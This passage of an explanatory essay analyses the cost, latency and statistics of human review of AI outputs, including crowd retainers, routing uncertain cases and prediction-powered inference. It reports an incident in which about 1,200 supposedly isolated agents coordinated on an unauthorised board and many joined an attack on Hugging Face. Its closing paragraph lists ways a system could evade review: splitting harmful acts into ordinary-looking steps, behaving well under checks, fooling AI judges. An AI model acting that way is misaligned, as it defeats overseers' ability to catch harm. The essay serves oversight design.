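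Giving each person less time can also increase the total time a developer pays for. Suppose one person is right 80 per cent of the time after ten minutes but only 70 per cent of the time after five. If three people take five minutes each and err independently, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The developer pays for 15 minutes of work instead of ten and gets a slightly less accurate label.

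The 80 and 70 per cent figures are assumptions, since neither the survey nor Bianet's article measured label accuracy. The survey was run by a union, so it probably attracted people with complaints. A developer could measure accuracy cheaply by giving workers the same set of questions with known answers under different time limits.

### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

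If each item takes one minute, reading everything once would take about 1,170 hours. Five independent readings would take about 5,800 hours and cost roughly $180,000 at $31 an hour, or about $650,000 at $111 an hour, Mercor's advertised average for experts. A large AI company could afford either sum after a serious incident.

The one-minute assumption is optimistic. A file of code can take an hour to understand, and a message such as "use the second route" means little to someone who hasn't read the earlier ones. Five readers who each see only that message could all approve it because they lack context, which is also why the players in Ought's programming relay missed a bug. Readers who follow one agent's messages from start to finish would have more context but need more time.

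Continuous review is far more expensive than a single investigation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. Assigning one person to each agent around the clock would take 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. At $31 an hour, their wages would come to $22 million a day, more than five times what Mercor says it pays all its contractors.

A lighter scheme would have people spend one minute on each hour of an agent's work. It would need only 500 people on duty at a time and cost about $370,000 a day. But an agent can produce much more in an hour than a person can read in a minute, so reviewers would have to rely on a summary or selection made by software.

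### Keeping a crowd on call

Getting a human judgement quickly requires available workers as well as money. If nobody is available when an item arrives, the developer has to wait for someone to notice it. Crowdsourcing researchers worked on this problem around 2010, when most results from Mechanical Turk took minutes or hours.

Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) built *VizWiz* to answer visual questions from blind people. A user took a photo and asked a question aloud, such as which tin in a row contained corn. The system began recruiting workers before the question was ready and had them practise on older questions until it arrived. In a trial with 11 blind users, the first answer took a little over two minutes on average. The wait was much shorter when workers were already in place.

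In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid workers half a cent a minute to stay available and let them do other things on their computers in the meantime. When a task arrived, a sound and a pop-up message called them back, and the system could assemble a group in about two seconds.

One application also sped up the work itself. Workers searched a short video for the best frame to use as a photograph. When several of them moved to the same part of the video, the software discarded the rest and had everyone search that part, repeating this until one frame remained. The search took about ten seconds. Early agreement saves time in this design, but a shared error at the start would remove the right answer before anyone had looked at it properly. Such an error matters little when choosing a photograph, but it could matter a great deal if the crowd were looking for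 a dangerous step in an agent's plan.

A retainer of half a cent a minute comes to 30 cents an hour, which assumes that people can earn money elsewhere while they wait. Keeping ten people on call around the clock at $31 an hour each costs $7,440 a day, even if no task arrives. Today's platforms can respond quickly without paying for waiting time because many workers refresh their screens unpaid. Victoria suspected that the extra hiring on her project was meant to keep tasks from sitting idle.

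### What more staff cannot speed up

Once people are available, two limits determine the shortest possible time for a job:

time ≥ the larger of (total work / number of people) and (longest sequence of steps)

Hiring more people saves time only when the work can be divided among them. Reading 70,000 messages once takes 1,170 people an hour, or twice as many people half an hour. But if a skilled programmer needs an hour to understand one file, the job takes an hour however many readers there are. In a tree of questions like Ought's, with seven levels and 15 minutes of work at each, the final answer takes at least 105 minutes if each person must wait for replies from the level below. Discussions and debates also add time, because each contribution has to follow the previous one.

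On Community Notes, much of the time before a note earns "helpful" status is probably spent waiting for enough suitable raters to see it, so more volunteers could shorten the delay. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent 20 minutes researching each question, but dividing that research among 20 people for one minute each would not produce equally good judgement.

These limits are important when a person has to approve an action before an agent carries it out. If 30,000 agents each take an action every ten seconds and software holds 1 per cent of the actions for approval, people have 108,000 decisions to make every hour. At one minute per decision, the work requires 1,800 people on duty, and each held action waits at least a minute. If each decision takes 20 minutes, the work requires 36,000 people, and hiring more would not shorten the 20 minutes. A developer could instead hold fewer actions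 or slow the agents down.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Most ways of saving human labour have people read only some of the outputs. The simplest is to judge a random sample and estimate from it how often the system fails. With 500 judgements and a true pass rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. This margin is almost the same whether the system produced 50,000 outputs or 50 million.

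Checking only a sample of verdicts leaves individual mistakes uncorrected. Routing addresses this by having an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the others to people. Suppose an AI judge gets 1,000 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, and 600 of those mistakes are among its 2,000 least confident verdicts. If people who are right 90 per cent of the time re-examine these 2,000, they leave 200 mistakes. With the 400 mistakes in the verdicts nobody re-examined, the total is 600 instead of 1,000, and people have read only a fifth of the cases.

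The 400 confident mistakes are the weak point because nobody reviews them. If the developer later retrains the AI judge only on cases that people reviewed, the judge may keep making the same mistakes. A check of 500 randomly chosen confident verdicts would find about 25 mistakes, which puts the error rate for confident verdicts at around 5 per cent, give or take two points. This check would cost a quarter as much as reviewing the uncertain cases and would show whether the developer can trust the confidence scores.

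Asking less of each specialist can also make a budget go further. In partitioned supervision, for example, each specialist only has to say whether the answer lies in their own field.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

AI labels cost little, and how closely they match human ones varies by task. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct the average of a large number of AI labels. To estimate a pass rate, it works like this:

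1. An AI judge labels N outputs, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Call its labels f.
2. People label a separate random sample of n outputs. Call their labels y. The AI judge labels these outputs too.
3. The developer takes the AI judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the AI judge on the small one:

estimate = average of f over N outputs + average of (y − f) over n outputs

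If the AI judge passes 83 per cent of the large set and is three points more lenient than people on the small set, the estimate is 80 per cent. This removes the AI judge's average bias even if nobody knows what caused it. The random error that remains has a variance of

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

Now take 50,000 AI labels and 500 human ones. Both people and the AI judge pass 80 per cent of outputs and they agree on 90 per cent, with the disagreements split equally between the two directions. The variance of f is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The difference y − f is 1 for 5 per cent of outputs, −1 for another 5 per cent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The total is

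0.16 / 50,000 + 0.10 / 500 ≈ 0.000203

Human labels alone have a variance of 0.16 / n, so reaching the same value would take 787 of them. Using 500 requires 36 per cent fewer human labels. With those 500 labels, the margin of error falls from 3.5 points to 2.8.

That is a small gain from 50,000 AI labels. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the second term, because people still have to measure how often and in which direction the AI judge is wrong. Even an unlimited number of AI labels would raise the equivalent to only 800. At 84 per cent agreement, the variance of the difference is 0.16 and the method saves nothing.

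A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example the best weight is about 0.68, which makes the 500 human labels worth about 940 and raises the saving to 47 per cent. The weighting also keeps the developer from doing noticeably worse than with human labels alone. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the data.

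Choosing which outputs people label can also reduce the number of labels needed. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, estimates how well an AI judge agrees with people. Other models first score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the AI judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all items. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, Metric Match needed 32.5 per cent fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and on one medical dataset it saved up to $1,041.67.

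Metric Match assumes that if a subset of the data represents the AI judge's agreement with other models, it also represents the judge's agreement with people. If the models share a mistake that people do not make, their agreement on those items does not help the method choose a representative subset. The method's estimates can also be biased, which Unell and colleagues accept in exchange for less random error when there are few labels.

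Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If people prefer confident wrong answers, prediction-powered inference will produce a statistically precise estimate that is biased towards that preference. It also estimates an average, so a developer cannot use it to identify which outputs failed.

### Rare and deliberate failures

An average is of little use when one failure can cause most of the harm. If a random sample of 500 outputs contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would mean 600,000 failures a day for a service that answers 100 million questions daily.

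A sample needs about 300,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. At $31 an hour, one five-minute judgement of each output costs $775,000 in total. If judges recognise the failure only 40 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent chance of detecting it requires 750,000 outputs and costs $1.9 million.

Directing people to suspicious outputs finds far more harmful ones than random sampling does. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and that software flags 1,000 outputs, including 80 of the harmful ones. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would include two harmful ones on average. Reading all 1,000 flagged outputs and a random 1,000 of the others takes the same amount of work and would include about 80. The developer can still estimate the overall rate of harmful outputs by counting each unflagged output in the sample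 99 times. But the estimate of how many the software missed will be poor, because the unflagged sample will usually contain none of the remaining 20.

Deliberate failures are harder to find because they may not be spread at random. METR reported that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who checked the full records of five randomly chosen agents would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one participant's. But if only ten of the 70,000 messages had revealed a plan, a reviewer who read a 1 per cent sample would have had about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of them, and would still have had to recognise what it meant.

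A system trying to avoid detection could divide a harmful act into steps that each look ordinary, so a reviewer who saw every step separately might approve them all. It could also behave well whenever it recognises a check, in which case the sample would measure only its behaviour under observation. It could evade software flags and confidence scores by writing outputs that look harmless to the AI judge. This would not help it evade an unannounced random check, but if it acts harmfully only once in 100,000 outputs, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the harmful one.
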